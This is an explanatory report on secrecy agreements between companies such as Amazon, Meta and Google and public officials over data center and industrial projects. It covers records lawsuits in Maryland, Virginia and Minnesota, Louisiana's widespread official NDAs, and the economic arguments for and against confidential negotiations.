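On October 19, 2021, the Alliance sent the county two requests for records from February through April 2021. One asked for the planning director's emails containing the word "Sugarloaf". The other asked for any county emails containing phrases linked to the revised draft, such as "critical digital infrastructure". The county acknowledged both requests that day. State law gave it 30 days to respond, but it sent nothing more for eight months, until the Alliance sued on June 24, 2022.

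The county blamed an administrative mistake. Andrew Ford, the assistant county attorney who handled records requests, testified that he had confused the Alliance with Stronghold, the nonprofit that owns the mountain. Stronghold had met with the county executive around the same time and seemed satisfied. The email search had also produced about 1,500 errors that someone would have to resolve, and Ford let the matter drop. The trial judge called his conduct "regrettable" but did not find a knowing and willful violation.

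Ford's mix-up could explain the first eight months, but not why the county released 20 documents and withheld 138 in August 2022, after it knew about the lawsuit. The Alliance's president, Steve Black, testified that the 20 were documents such as meeting agendas and staff reports that anyone could find online.

### The exemptions Frederick County claimed

The county had to list the withheld records and give a reason for each. Judge Harrell (2025) tallied the reasons in an earlier appellate opinion in the case, *Sugarloaf Alliance, Inc. v. Frederick County, Maryland*. The county claimed executive privilege and the deliberative-process privilege, which protect officials' internal discussions before a decision, for all 138 records. For 120 of them, it also cited an exemption for memos within or between agencies. It said 11 contained legal advice and only four contained confidential commercial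 information. The county did not list an NDA as a reason for withholding any record.

The county was therefore mostly trying to protect its own discussions, not Amazon's business secrets. That made its case harder, because Maryland law required it to show that releasing such discussions would be contrary to the public interest. On June 8, 2023, Judge Robert Greenberg ruled that the county had not shown this. In its list, the county did not explain whether the documents had been vital to any decision, or whether it could have released the facts in them and blacked out the rest.

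Greenberg ordered the county to release 125 records, according to the local radio report *Frederick County Must Turn Over Documents Connected To Sugarloaf Treasured Landscape Management* (McManus, 2023). He read the others privately and decided in September that the county had properly withheld 14 documents as legal advice or confidential commercial information. The county had already released several of them.

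The order came almost 20 months after the Alliance's request. By then, the county council had already approved the Sugarloaf plan, in 2022. The county obeyed the order without appealing. It later tried to challenge the order during a dispute over legal fees, but the Appellate Court refused to consider the challenge because the records were already public. No higher court has therefore ruled on whether Greenberg applied the exemptions correctly.

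### What the released records say

Greenberg wrote that the documents suggested the county had been courting Amazon Web Services privately while holding purportedly open meetings on the plan, "apparently under a non-disclosure agreement". The lawsuit revealed much more about the talks than about any such agreement. In its earlier account of the closed session, Boondoggle reported that council members said they had not signed an NDA with Amazon and that the county would not say whether its staff had.

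Black testified that the records identified the farmland under consideration and the project's timetable. They also showed how heavily county staff had been involved in drafting ordinances. The county planned to allow data centers in rural areas through a "floating zone", a zoning category that a government creates first and applies to particular parcels later. Black also said the records showed that officials meant to push public participation aside "no matter what the opposition was". This is an opponent's summary of the documents, but Greenberg agreed that releasing them had brought a significant public benefit.

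Pat Garofalo, who writes the Boondoggle newsletter, published some of the emails in *REVEALED*. The Alliance gave him records it had obtained through the lawsuit and through requests to state agencies. The emails about NDAs date from the summer of 2019, well outside the period covered by the lawsuit, so they almost certainly came from the state agencies.

They are mainly between Jayson Knott, a senior director at the Maryland Department of Commerce, and Tony Burkart, an economic development manager at Amazon Web Services. Amazon wanted the state to invite proposals from communities without naming the company. Roger Wehner, who ran economic development for Amazon Web Services, said the company typically used its NDA once it had narrowed the list and was visiting in person.

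Knott offered to show Burkart possible sites and asked whether county officials should come along. Burkart did not object, but he wanted an NDA first and asked whether the officials would sign Amazon's "stock NDA", since there was little time to negotiate one. "The county would most definitely sign your NDA," Knott replied. Knott worked for the state, not the county, and county officials had not yet been told which company they would be dealing with.

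Burkart also asked Knott to keep landowners and developers away from the visit. In another email, Knott told colleagues that Amazon would need to lay fiber along state highways, and that the public notice involved might reveal its identity. He planned to argue for doing it anonymously, but Garofalo does not report whether he succeeded.

One county planner wrote that the county was "scrambling to change the zoning" for a user that already had sites in mind, and called this "almost spot zoning". Spot zoning is rezoning that singles out a small area for special treatment. Another planner wanted the proposal handled openly, so that planners would not be accused of "secrecy, insincerity, obfuscation, dishonesty or even deception". That planner wrote that elected officials should make the decision if citizens opposed the proposal.

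### Garofalo's interpretation

The emails Garofalo quotes support a milder account than his claims that Amazon "colluded" with state officials and that the Commerce Department actively pushed NDAs. Amazon asked for the NDA, and Knott promoted it by assuring the company that the county would sign. Wehner had also asked whether the state had its own confidentiality arrangement and offered to adapt Amazon's process to Maryland. The department could have responded by suggesting something less restrictive, but the published emails do not show that it did.

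He also argues that Maryland would do better with an open process because another company might pay more for the land or create more jobs. He may be right, but the emails are not enough to establish this.

Garofalo has disclosed that he advised some of the residents fighting the project, so he is not a neutral reader of these records. The Sugarloaf Alliance, which supplied the documents, was a party to the dispute. It also accuses the Commerce Department of repeating a developer's talking points in its letter about the plan. But Greenberg, who had no such stake, too concluded that the county had been negotiating with Amazon in private.

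The judge was more sympathetic to the officials than Garofalo was. He wrote that some were "uncomfortably caught in the middle", trying to attract a large company while keeping the confidentiality it required. He also wrote that fear of embarrassment could have motivated their reluctance to release the records.

### What happened to the Frederick project

Amazon did not get the land it wanted. The council restored the original boundary when it approved the plan, months before Greenberg's order. Public opposition therefore probably did more than the lawsuit to stop the project. Residents had noticed the changes in the draft on their own, and a local newspaper reported the secret talks in January 2023, according to a resident's letter in Frederick County's planning files. Black told the court that the records would still be useful if another company tried the same thing.

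The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat To Local* links Amazon Web Services and the developer Rowan to projects in Frederick. Frederick County later adopted a data center ordinance after months of studying the industry elsewhere, particularly in neighboring Loudoun County, Virginia, according to Conduit Street's *Judge Quashes Frederick Data Center Referendum Petition* (2026). Opponents petitioned for a public vote on it. *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules* (Berg, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in June 2026 that the county's charter did not allow a referendum on such an ordinance.

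The dispute over the Alliance's legal costs lasted longer than the dispute over the records. The Alliance asked for $48,813.62. Greenberg found the amount reasonable but awarded $25,000, noting that he ascribed "no evil motive" to county officials and that taxpayers would have to pay. The Public Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, asked the state's Supreme Court to review the reduction. On July 14, 2026, the court ruled 4–3 that neither point was a proper reason to cut the award and told the trial court to reconsider it.

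Watts reasoned that many people could not afford to enforce the records law if they had to pay their own lawyers. Justice Gould, dissenting, thought a judge should consider whether taxpayers were getting their money's worth. Almost five years after its request, the Alliance still did not know how much it would recover. That uncertainty could easily discourage a smaller group from suing over an NDA.

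### How Maryland courts treat business information

Maryland law protects a company's information more strongly than it protects officials' own discussions. Officials must withhold confidential commercial information, even if they want to release it. An NDA can help a company argue that its information is confidential.

The leading recent case, *The Abell Foundation v. Baltimore Development Corporation, et al.*, concerned a Baltimore office tower. The city had given the tower's developer a tax break in return for a possible share of the profits, and later gave up that share for $1.5 million. The Abell Foundation, a local charity, wanted the developer's financial records to check whether the price was fair. In an August 2024 opinion by Judge Arthur, the Appellate Court ruled that the city could keep the records secret.

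The court adopted a test that the US Supreme Court set out in 2019 for the federal records law. Under that test, information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company does not have to prove, as some older federal decisions had required, that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm.

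An NDA signed before a company hands over its plans would be an obvious way to prove the assurance of confidentiality. It would not protect information that the company shares freely elsewhere, or make a county planner's complaint about zoning count as Amazon's commercial information. The US Supreme Court did not decide whether an assurance is necessary, so some company records may stay secret even where no official has signed anything.

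Lawsuits over this exemption can outlast a zoning decision. In July 2012, Jayson Amster sued for a copy of a Whole Foods lease after the landlord had given Prince George's County a redacted version during a zoning application. In 2017, Maryland's highest court threw out a ruling for the county (Justia, *Amster v. Baker*), and courts were still issuing opinions in the dispute when The Daily Record (2019) covered it.

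### Orange County and Wilderness Crossing

The Orange County case involved a much larger development, Wilderness Crossing, which would cover about 2,600 acres near two Civil War battlefields. It could include up to 5,000 homes and hundreds of acres of shops and other businesses. More than 750 acres could go to industry, probably including millions of square feet of data centers. The Piedmont Environmental Council, a land trust that opposes the project, worried about traffic, pollution from abandoned gold mines and demand on the Rapidan River, the area's only source of drinking water.

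The council asked for records about the rezoning in September 2022. The county sent emails with senders, recipients and seemingly random words blacked out. It first gave no explanation, then cited attorney-client privilege and an exemption for proprietary information. It refused to release its NDAs, even with parts blacked out. In April 2023 the Board of Supervisors approved the rezoning, the largest in the county's history.

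The Piedmont Environmental Council sued Orange County on November 9, 2023, and asked the court to make the county produce the NDAs. The county handed them over a week later, the day before a scheduled hearing, according to *Breaking update on PEC’s VFOIA lawsuit against Orange County* (Miller, 2023). Ten local officials, including elected supervisors, had signed agreements "for the benefit of Amazon.com, Inc. and its affiliates". Virginia Mercury's *FOIA Friday* (2023) also reported the release of the 10 agreements.

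The group had requested the records seven months before the vote and received the NDAs seven months after it. Unlike Pima County's supervisors, some Orange County supervisors had signed NDAs themselves, and residents who spoke to them about the rezoning did not know this.

The case ended in December 2023, after the county released other documents and a list of what it was still withholding. According to the Piedmont Environmental Council (2024), the records showed that the state's economic development agency had brokered the relationship with Amazon, that Amazon wanted to deal only with officials who had signed NDAs, and that someone at the county had excluded planning commissioners who asked to join the discussions. The group's president, Chris Miller, said the documents also showed that officials had failed to ask hard questions about power and water. These are the plaintiff's descriptions,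 and the last is the least certain, since officials may have asked such questions by phone or in person.

According to the American Battlefield Trust, a preservation group, the records also showed that Amazon had been involved since at least April 2022, a year before the vote.

### Orange County's defense and the Virginia exemption

Orange County based its defense on claimed exemptions, which it never had to argue at a hearing. Miller thinks officials gave up the records because they knew withholding them was illegal. They may also have wanted to avoid the cost of going to court. The case produced no ruling on whether the NDAs were exempt.

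A resident later asked the county for any NDAs with potential data center developers. Staff had signed two. The county first withheld both on its interim lawyer's advice, according to a county statement published by SWVA Today. It cited a Virginia exemption for certain economic development records that contain proprietary information and that a company supplied under a promise of confidentiality. The supervisors then ordered the release of both agreements in full. The county said it was committed to balancing transparency with its duty to protect legally exempt information.

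An NDA can supply the promise this exemption requires, but the record must also contain proprietary information that came from the company. A whole NDA seems unlikely to qualify, since much of it sets out what the officials have agreed to do. The current Virginia Freedom of Information Act also has a section on the "duty to redact" records that are only partly exempt. If Amazon's name or some detail in the agreements had been proprietary, the county would have had a better case for redacting it than for withholding the agreements entirely.

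The exemption is also optional. Custodians may disclose such records at their discretion unless another law forbids it, according to the statute as quoted in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 282* (2016). The supervisors used that discretion when they released the two later agreements.

Disclosing the Amazon agreements did not undo the rezoning. The American Battlefield Trust and others had challenged the rezoning in a separate lawsuit in May 2023, six months before the NDAs became public. On September 16, 2025, a judge dismissed three of their seven claims and let the other four proceed, according to the trust's timeline (2026). Some of the surviving claims allege that the county violated state law on rezonings and public hearings. The Piedmont Environmental Council (2025) welcomed the decision and called the approval process "reckless and secretive". After the ruling, the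 trust said the court had not yet set a trial date.

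## Northwest Louisiana: agreements signed by elected officials

In November 2025, Abigail Whittington heard that a data center might be coming to Shreveport, her hometown in northwest Louisiana. She asked the mayor, along with state senators and representatives from Caddo and Bossier parishes, but none gave her an answer. On February 23, 2026, Governor Jeff Landry announced that Amazon would invest $12 billion in AI data center campuses in the two parishes.

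Many of the officials had signed NDAs, according to The Lens' *‘A muzzle on elected officials’*. The article is a later version of an investigation by the Gulf States Newsroom, a group of public radio stations, and Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom. The original version reported that all the officials had signed. The later wording is safer, since at least one local lawmaker, Danny McCormick, had not. McCormick, a Republican who represents rural Caddo Parish, said nobody had asked him to sign, probably "because they know my feelings on it". He also said he had not known about the Amazon project before the announcement, so he could not have told Whittington about it.

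Residents had discussed another proposed data center, in Shreveport, at public hearings since September 2025, according to BIZ Magazine, a local business publication. This was apparently Resilient Park, which Landry left out of the February announcement. The rumor Whittington heard may have been about that project. But residents were weighing its benefits and drawbacks without knowing that Amazon planned several campuses nearby.

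They had little time to react once they found out. Louisiana Economic Development announced in *Amazon Selects Louisiana for $12 Billion Data Center Campuses* that construction would begin "in the coming weeks" and promised 540 permanent jobs on the sites. The leaders of the Shreveport City Council (2026) welcomed the investment the same day.

### What the records show

The two newsrooms obtained records of NDAs from Louisiana Economic Development (LED), the state agency that recruits employers. At least 50 public officials had signed one since Landry took office in early 2024. No elected official had signed one with the agency during former governor John Bel Edwards's last four years in office. Susan Bourgeois, the agency's secretary, called the practice a "very intentional decision" under Landry.

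Michigan Public reported that by August 2026 the newsrooms had found at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials. KPEL's *As SpaceX Nears a Vermilion Parish Deal* instead gives 54 as the number of officials. The number of agreements could differ from the number of officials because one official can sign several agreements.

Most of the signers appear to be state legislators. Thirty of the 39 senators had signed at least one NDA with the agency, according to Baton Rouge Business Report's *State lawmaker discovers he’s bound by an NDA he doesn’t remember signing*. At least 14 of the 105 House members had also signed, including the speaker and several committee chairs, according to KATC's *Some Louisiana lawmakers backing out of NDAs*. The investigation found at least one signer for each of Louisiana's 64 parishes, so it must have counted some legislators once for each parish they represent.

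The count includes only elected officials. The governor's office separately required more than 100 state employees to sign NDAs, KPEL reported.

The 54 agreements cover many kinds of projects, including Amazon's campuses, Meta's Hyperion data center in Richland Parish, Applied Digital's campus in Rapides Parish, a Hyundai steel mill and a SpaceX launch site. Lieutenant Governor Billy Nungesser signed one to join talks about a golf tournament, for which the legislature later allocated $7 million.

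The published totals do not show how many of the agreements concern data centers. That number would be hard to interpret anyway, because some legislators signed general NDAs covering every project they discuss with the agency. The totals are therefore useful mainly as evidence of how many Louisiana politicians have promised secrecy.

### Who wrote the agreements

Louisiana legislators signed nondisclosure agreements themselves, and many of the agreements were with a state agency instead of a company. In Pima County, by contrast, a procurement director signed Amazon's agreement, and supervisors who had not signed it later questioned whether it could bind them.

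The agency uses a standard nondisclosure form when it brings elected officials into early negotiations. Under the form, confidential information includes technical, financial or business information about a prospective company, and signers may not reveal the company's name. The agency gives each project a code name, such as "Project Gondor". For some projects, the company also brings an agreement that its own lawyers drafted. Bourgeois confirmed that Meta required everyone in the Hyperion negotiations to sign a Meta NDA before taking part.

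Landry himself signed a nondisclosure agreement with Laidley LLC, Meta's shell company, on April 23, 2024. According to WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026), the agreement's existence is confidential, as is the case with Amazon's agreement with Pima County. Neither side can make a public announcement about the relationship without the other's written approval. The agreement runs for five years after the relationship ends, and indefinitely for trade secrets, though either side can terminate it with 30 days' notice.

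The public-records clause in Landry's agreement is stricter than Pima County's, which left Amazon to ask a court to block a release. It requires the side that received the information to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to limit the disclosure and to seek a protective order. The governor's office could therefore have to go to court to keep its own records from a resident. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, said such terms turn public-records laws "on their head".

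In Rapides Parish, local officials signed NDAs directly with the developer, Applied Digital. Ralph Hennessy, executive director of the development board that negotiated the deal, said the company required them. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said it generally deferred to local officials on how to inform the public: "We don't really dictate that." But the contracts prohibited those officials from releasing information, so they had little to decide until the company agreed to speak. At the June town hall, officials and company representatives said an environmental study had found negligible effects, then acknowledged that they would not release the study.

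It is less clear whether Amazon asked officials in northwest Louisiana to sign its own NDA form. Shreveport's mayor, Tom Arceneaux, told the newsrooms that he had signed an NDA at the request of a company with a "major project", but would not name the company or describe the project. It was the first NDA he had signed in three years as mayor, and he had taken part in earlier business discussions without one.

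Whether Amazon's October pledge could affect an agreement depends on who wrote it. An NDA between the state agency and a senator does not need Amazon's signature, so even if Amazon stopped using NDAs with government agencies, as Garman promised, the senator would still have to keep quiet about Amazon's next project. Amazon will lease the northwest Louisiana campuses from STACK, a Denver developer, according to BIZ Magazine. Any NDAs between STACK and local officials would raise the same question as the consultant's agreement in Wharton County, Texas.

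### What a signer can still say and vote on

The NDAs restrict what legislators can say, but none of the reported terms stops them from voting. Many legislators with general NDAs sit on committees that consider bills that could benefit the agency's projects. Bourgeois said they would be unable to discuss those projects if asked about them at the legislature. A committee could therefore vote on a tax exemption when some members know which company wants it but cannot tell the others.

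The SpaceX project shows how much can depend on such votes. WRKF's *Inside Louisiana's $100 billion SpaceX deal* (2026) reports that dozens of state and local officials signed NDAs for the project, code-named "Project Osprey". Landry signed new laws exempting aerospace companies from property taxes, some nuisance claims and public-records laws. The state offered SpaceX tax breaks worth an estimated $27.5 billion.

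A legislator who signs a general NDA cannot know which projects it will cover. In 2026, Senator Bob Hensgens, a Republican from Abbeville, publicly refused to sign an NDA about a rumored aerospace project because he wanted to talk to residents. On July 20, LED told him that he had been bound since September 2025 by a general NDA, which he did not remember signing, that covered all of LED's prospective projects through 2027.

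The agency rescinded the agreement the same day at Hensgens's request, but its terms continue to apply for one year to any confidential information he had already received. He said this made no difference to him because he had not discussed any projects with the agency.

His case also suggests that signers can repeat information they get from other sources. Hensgens had commented publicly on the aerospace rumors while the general NDA was in force, and he said the agency never warned him that he might be violating it. He said the little he knew had come from elsewhere. A more cautious legislator might say nothing, especially if it were hard to prove where a fact came from.

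The question that divided Tucson's city council also applies to Louisiana's utility regulator, the Public Service Commission, whose five members are elected. The commission must approve energy service agreements before the grid can serve a large project that uses a lot of power. Its executive secretary signed an NDA. Davante Lewis, a commissioner who has not signed one, said the secretary did not believe he was signing "on behalf of all of us", according to the radio station ALT 92.3. If that is right, the commissioners remain free to speak about what they know, though they may know less than their staff.

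Bourgeois's answer for residents whose representatives could not talk to them was that communities opposed to data centers should adopt zoning policies against them "from the beginning, not when a project comes". That could work for a parish that already expects proposals, but it would not have helped Whittington much, because she was trying to find out whether there was a project to oppose.

### Why officials signed

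Bourgeois said NDAs let the state bring more officials into negotiations, and earlier, without risking a leak that could make it lose the deal. She said the agency used them "to be more forthcoming". It offered general NDAs to all senators and selected House members so that they would not have to sign a new one for each project.

Senator Jeremy Stine gave a similar reason for signing, arguing that NDAs let legislators take part in negotiations that the governor's office had previously handled alone. He could not name a project that his own NDA had brought to his region.

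The evidence partly supports them, since signing does seem to have given legislators access. Hensgens said that refusing the aerospace NDA had left him uninformed, and McCormick, who signed nothing, learned of Amazon's plans only when the public did. But the state chose to make access depend on a signature, and no elected official signed with the agency in Edwards's last four years, which suggests that it had other ways to recruit companies. West Feliciana Parish also did without NDAs.

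Joseph Orgeron, a Republican representative who signed an NDA about the Hyundai mill, did not regret it but said it was "maybe not a great thing" if every negotiation with a business required one. Nungesser wrote that he believed in full disclosure except when the state was competing with another state or entity. The newsrooms tried repeatedly to ask the 50 officials then on their list why they had signed, but only Arceneaux, Orgeron and Nungesser answered.

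Securities law gives companies another reason to use NDAs. Applied Digital is publicly traded, and news of an unannounced campus could move its share price. Cummins said an NDA protects local officials from unknowingly breaking insider trading rules, which many of them do not understand. He also said he would love to stop using NDAs because they feel "sneaky to people".

An NDA may include a warning about those rules, but it does not prevent trading. Julia Letlow, a Louisiana congresswoman, signed one with Laidley in June 2024 and began buying Meta and Nvidia stock within months. She did not disclose the trades for more than a year, although federal law requires disclosure within 45 days, according to KPEL. Her spokesperson said she had not directed or known about the trades and that the NDA had played no role.

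The securities argument also justifies less secrecy than Louisiana's forms require. It is a good reason to keep a listed company's plans secret until the company announces them, but a weaker reason to hide the terms of a tax break afterward or to ask a senator to promise secrecy about projects that do not exist yet.

### After the announcement

Within six months, Amazon raised its planned investment in the project to $18 billion and added a campus in Shreveport, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*.

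At least 44 legislators had signed NDAs, and by then the agreements had become a political problem for some of them. Four asked the agency to cancel theirs. Joy Walters, a Democratic representative from the Caddo area, did so because constituents were upset about the Amazon data center. The other three were Republican senators, including Hensgens.

Residents and advocacy groups also went to court. In May 2026, Louisiana Voice's *The battle continues to rage over the legality of NDAs* reported that Judge Cody Martin had ordered Ascension Parish to release its NDAs related to industrial projects. Martin rejected both public-records exemptions the parish had claimed, and the parish appealed. The case does not involve Amazon, but the ruling, if upheld on appeal, would help people seeking the release of similar agreements in other parishes. WWNO's *Nondisclosure agreements* reported that Vermilion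 Parish residents sued over the SpaceX deal, alleging that officials had violated the open-meetings law to keep its details secret.

Landry defended the practice in August, telling the Louisiana Radio Network that companies did not want their plans to leak before they could close a deal, and that the state was not hiding anything because "when we complete a deal, we announce it". That was how it had worked in Caddo and Bossier parishes. But Whittington objected to any elected official signing an NDA about a project coming to "the people's city".

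Amazon made its pledge on October 2. Two weeks later Nungesser, who had signed a general NDA himself, argued that the public deserved to know what the state gives up to win these deals (Hawkins, 2026, *Q&A*). By late October, voters on both the left and the right were criticizing the agreements, according to *How NDAs are reshaping Louisiana politics* (Hawkins, 2026).

The state did not change its practice. On November 16, Bourgeois said the agency would "stay the course" despite criticism from legislators and residents (Hawkins, 2026, *State officials defend NDAs, say they will continue to use them*). If Amazon proposes another Louisiana campus, the agency can still ask legislators to sign its standard nondisclosure agreement before telling them about the project.

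## The arguments for and against confidential negotiations

Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, says her agency needs NDAs to recruit companies. "Without NDAs, our work, frankly, just doesn't happen," she said, according to Michigan Public. But Melissa Henry, a resident of Pine Island, Minnesota, told state legislators in March 2026 that officials who had signed NDAs could not tell residents much about a huge data center her city was considering, even if they wanted to.

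### Competitors and land prices

Large technology companies argue that competitors could learn from what the companies tell a county. Google and others say NDAs let them talk to officials while protecting building designs, new technology and their wider infrastructure plans, Bisnow reports. In Saint Charles, Missouri, Mayor Dan Borgmeyer said he pleaded with developers for months to let him share details of Project Cumulus. They refused, citing competition, according to Kainz.

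Kenny Havard, who did not use NDAs in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, accepts that a company may need one before it shares proprietary information. But he thinks land sales and tax incentives "should be out in the open" because they affect citizens. Construction is under way in the parish, so at least one developer could accept disclosing the kind of water and power figures that Google kept secret in Lenoir, North Carolina.

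Companies also want to avoid paying more for land. Neila Wilson, who oversees data center engineering for Visa, told an industry conference in May 2026 that once a seller knows who is buying, "the price goes up exponentially". The problem is worse when a project needs several parcels, because each owner can hold out for more. Jonathan Cotter of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce warned that the added cost could stop projects that would bring jobs and tax revenue, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities*.

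However, the extra money would go to local landowners, who are constituents too. If the county owns the land, as Pima County did, a higher price benefits taxpayers. Landowners may also care about more than the price. In Mason County, Kentucky, the Huddleston family agreed to sell land for $60,000 an acre, then learned from neighbors that the buyer wanted it for a data center and asked the county's development authority to release them from the contract.

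The argument about land prices also stops applying once a company holds options on all the land it needs, because the contracts fix the price and publicity can no longer raise it. Companies often reach that point before the county holds a hearing on the rezoning.

### Abandoned and lost projects

Companies look at many sites and build on few. Darren Jablonsky, who directs economic development for St. Louis County, Minnesota, said his office handles thousands of questions a year from companies that may never submit a proposal. If the county announced every inquiry, residents might spend months fighting projects that nobody was going to build.

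There is a good argument for a short NDA while a company works out whether a project is viable. Nick Phillips of Applied Digital told North Dakota legislators that the company's NDA there covered this stage, lasted about six weeks, and ended as permitting began. But at the same hearing, State Senator Tim Mathern said residents around Harwood had learned of an Applied Digital project only six weeks before the company planned to break ground, according to Beach (2026), in *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*. If they were talking about the same project, ending the NDA before construction didn't ensure that residents found out early.

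Other NDAs cover much longer periods. The Duluth Monitor found that St. Louis County employees began signing them for a proposed data center in Hermantown in October 2024, and that the county's communications director signed one in September 2025. She said she signed to join the discussions and prepare accurate information in case the proposal advanced.

Local officials worry most about losing a project. Mason County has lost more than 5 percent of its jobs since 2018, and Tyler McHugh, who runs its industrial development authority, expected about 400 well-paid jobs from the data center. He said he would gladly announce everything he knew through a megaphone downtown, but the fight on Facebook would put the company off. John Estill, the county attorney, said NDAs were "part of the landscape" for any county that wanted to attract businesses. Even State Senator Steve Drazkowski, a Republican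 who co-sponsored a Minnesota bill to ban them, said officials often feel they have to use them, according to KVRR's *Bipartisan bill banning local officials from signing NDAs moving through Legislature*.

Officials in Monticello, Minnesota, refused to sign NDAs, and data center developers kept meeting with them, according to a residents' group there. David Tolson, chief executive of the developer DBT Data, said his company won support in a community that had rejected five earlier projects because their backers would not name the end user or share other key details. DBT promised to show residents detailed plans before filing them.

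These are success stories, though, and failures are harder to find because a county that refuses an NDA and never hears from the company again may not know what it lost. Bourgeois could be right about only some companies. A county also takes a greater risk if it refuses while its neighbors sign, so its fear of losing a project doesn't show that a state would lose projects if all its counties refused. The state would still have to compete with other states.

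Defenders add that NDAs are normal in economic development. Matt Baumgartner, president of the Duluth Chamber of Commerce, called them "standard practice across Minnesota and the country". To check, the Duluth Monitor asked St. Louis County for every NDA its employees had signed in the previous five years. The county produced 23, of which 22 concerned the Hermantown data center and one was with an information technology company.

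One county's experience doesn't show how common NDAs are nationally, and Louisiana officials have signed them for a steel mill and a golf tournament. Public utilities also use them. Missouri River Energy Services, which supplies power to 61 municipal utilities, told Minnesota legislators that many owners of power projects will not discuss a sale without an NDA. In those deals, however, a public utility is the buyer and a good price helps its customers, while in a data center deal the company negotiating with the local government is usually the one that wants secrecy.

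### Answering to voters

Pat Garofalo, who campaigns against secret subsidy deals, objects to the agreements on principle. He told Kainz that officials are "answerable first to the voters and to their constituents". Some people in the industry agree, including Dan Golding, chief technology officer of Appleby Strategy Group. He said that trying to make elected officials sign NDAs "sort of subverts the democratic process".

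Defenders of confidential negotiations can reply that officials already keep some matters confidential, including in closed sessions that state law permits, and that voters can judge the result. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, argued that almost every data center now goes through a public process that "exposes all of the information", whether or not anyone signed an NDA.

If Ciccone is right, secrecy in the early stages does little harm. But the public process has to reveal the important facts while residents can still affect the decision. Garofalo's brief on data center deals notes that operators often refuse to disclose how much water a site will need because they consider the number proprietary. Without it, neither residents nor the officials who vote can weigh the site's water use against the promised tax revenue.

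### Pine Island, Minnesota

Pine Island, a city of about 4,000 people near Rochester, shows how little a public process can reveal. City officials were discussing a possible data center by January 2024, according to Goodhue County District Court's *Order and Memorandum Granting Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). On November 15, 2024, the city administrator signed an NDA with the developer, Ryan Companies, which was acting for an unnamed client. The client had its own right to enforce the agreement. The City of Pine Island (2026) named Google as the first tenant on February 24, 2026, more than two years after talks began.

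It is unclear when officials learned that the client was Google, but by February 2025 Ryan Companies had told the city in talking points that it would build the campus for a single client, an American "Fortune 200 Company".

Residents had some official notice. In March 2025 the city announced an environmental review on its website and in local papers, and took comments for 30 days. It described two possible developments, a "Technology Center" and a technology center combined with light industry. The final review defined a data center generically but didn't describe the one the developer was planning, and it referred to a future time "when a specific tenant(s) are identified". The city council approved the review on September 16, 2025.

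Aubree Derksen, who organized opposition to the project, said residents found out about the data center that month, four months before the city gave its final approvals in January 2026. Someone who had read the March notice closely would have had about ten months' warning, but would not have known that a single large company was already behind the plan.

The mayor and council members had not signed the NDA, but Derksen said it still affected what they could tell residents. When residents questioned a new council member, he said he did not know the answers and would have to ask the city administrator. The city attorney later told residents to send all their questions to her. The city said the NDAs did not stop it from releasing information. Drazkowski, whose district includes Pine Island, said he learned of Google's role only the day before the announcement, according to KLFD's *Data center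 transparency bills earn bipartisan support*.

In October 2025, the Minnesota Center for Environmental Advocacy sued the city and the developer, arguing that they had planned a specific large project all along and should have followed stricter review procedures. Judge Patrick Biren halted construction on May 22, 2026. He wrote that most, if not all, of the evidence for a single large project had come from the group's public-records request, which the city still had not fully answered. He found that the group might win but did not decide whether the review was unlawful.

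The parties settled in October 2026. Google and Ryan Companies must now give state regulators a detailed analysis of water use, energy use, noise and light, and the public will be able to comment on a plan to reduce the project's effects. Construction cannot start until the city and the state agency approve that plan, according to MPR News' *Proposed Google data center in Pine Island to undergo new environmental review* (2026). The city's earlier approvals remain in place. Residents will get the kind of information Ciccone described, but only after a lawsuit and the council's main votes.

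The project's supporters could have made their case much earlier. Interim mayor Brandi Veith Staloch expects $131 million in new property tax revenue and about $25 million for the schools, compared with $36 million in tax incentives for Google. Mark Lang, a pilot who ran for mayor because of the project, said residents felt "betrayed, let down", according to MPR News' *Across Minnesota, opposition to data centers is a political campaign season rallying* (2026). The most common complaint he heard while knocking on doors was that the project seemed to have appeared without warning.

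Late notice may also have hurt the developer, Ryan Companies, which told the court that a delay could cost $5 million or more. But the lawsuit was about the environmental review, and opponents might have sued even if the city had named Google in 2024.

Residents elsewhere have reacted similarly. At a meeting in Boyd County, Kentucky, much of the anger was that officials had known about a proposed campus for months, and one resident told them they were "starting it off shady". *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that community resistance and secrecy made up the second-largest group of arguments against data centers, at 34.2 percent. That figure combines secrecy with general resistance, and Reddit users are not representative of any county's residents.

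Openness does not make a data center popular. Residents of West Feliciana Parish can read the documents, but they still worry about water, power, noise and tax breaks.

### A hypothetical bidding contest

David Cuillier, the freedom of information specialist, argues that companies control information to gain an advantage as they shop for the best deal. Uptime Institute agrees that NDAs can let developers "play one location off against another".

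In a hypothetical example, a company will build one data center in either Adams County or Baker County, and both sites suit it equally well. After the cost of serving it, the project would be worth $50 million to Adams and $30 million to Baker. Neither county will offer more in incentives than the project is worth to it.

Suppose first that both counties have signed NDAs and each knows only its own offer. Baker has offered $25 million. The company tells Adams that beating the competition will take $45 million. Adams cannot check this by calling Baker, because its NDA, like Pima County's, makes even the existence of the talks confidential. Adams agrees, and its residents keep $5 million of the $50 million benefit.

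Now suppose both counties publish their offers and can raise them. Baker stops at $30 million, and Adams wins with $31 million. Adams's residents keep $19 million, $14 million more than before.

Secrecy could also help Adams. If each county had to make a single final offer without seeing the other's, Baker might offer $15 million and Adams $20 million. Adams would then keep $30 million. With open offers, Baker would see the $20 million and offer more, and Adams would again pay $31 million.

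The result therefore depends on whether Adams overestimates or underestimates its rival, and on whether Baker can respond. *A Race beyond the Bottom* (2013), an economics paper on competition for investment, stresses the second factor. In sealed bidding, a higher offer cannot prompt a rival to raise its own.

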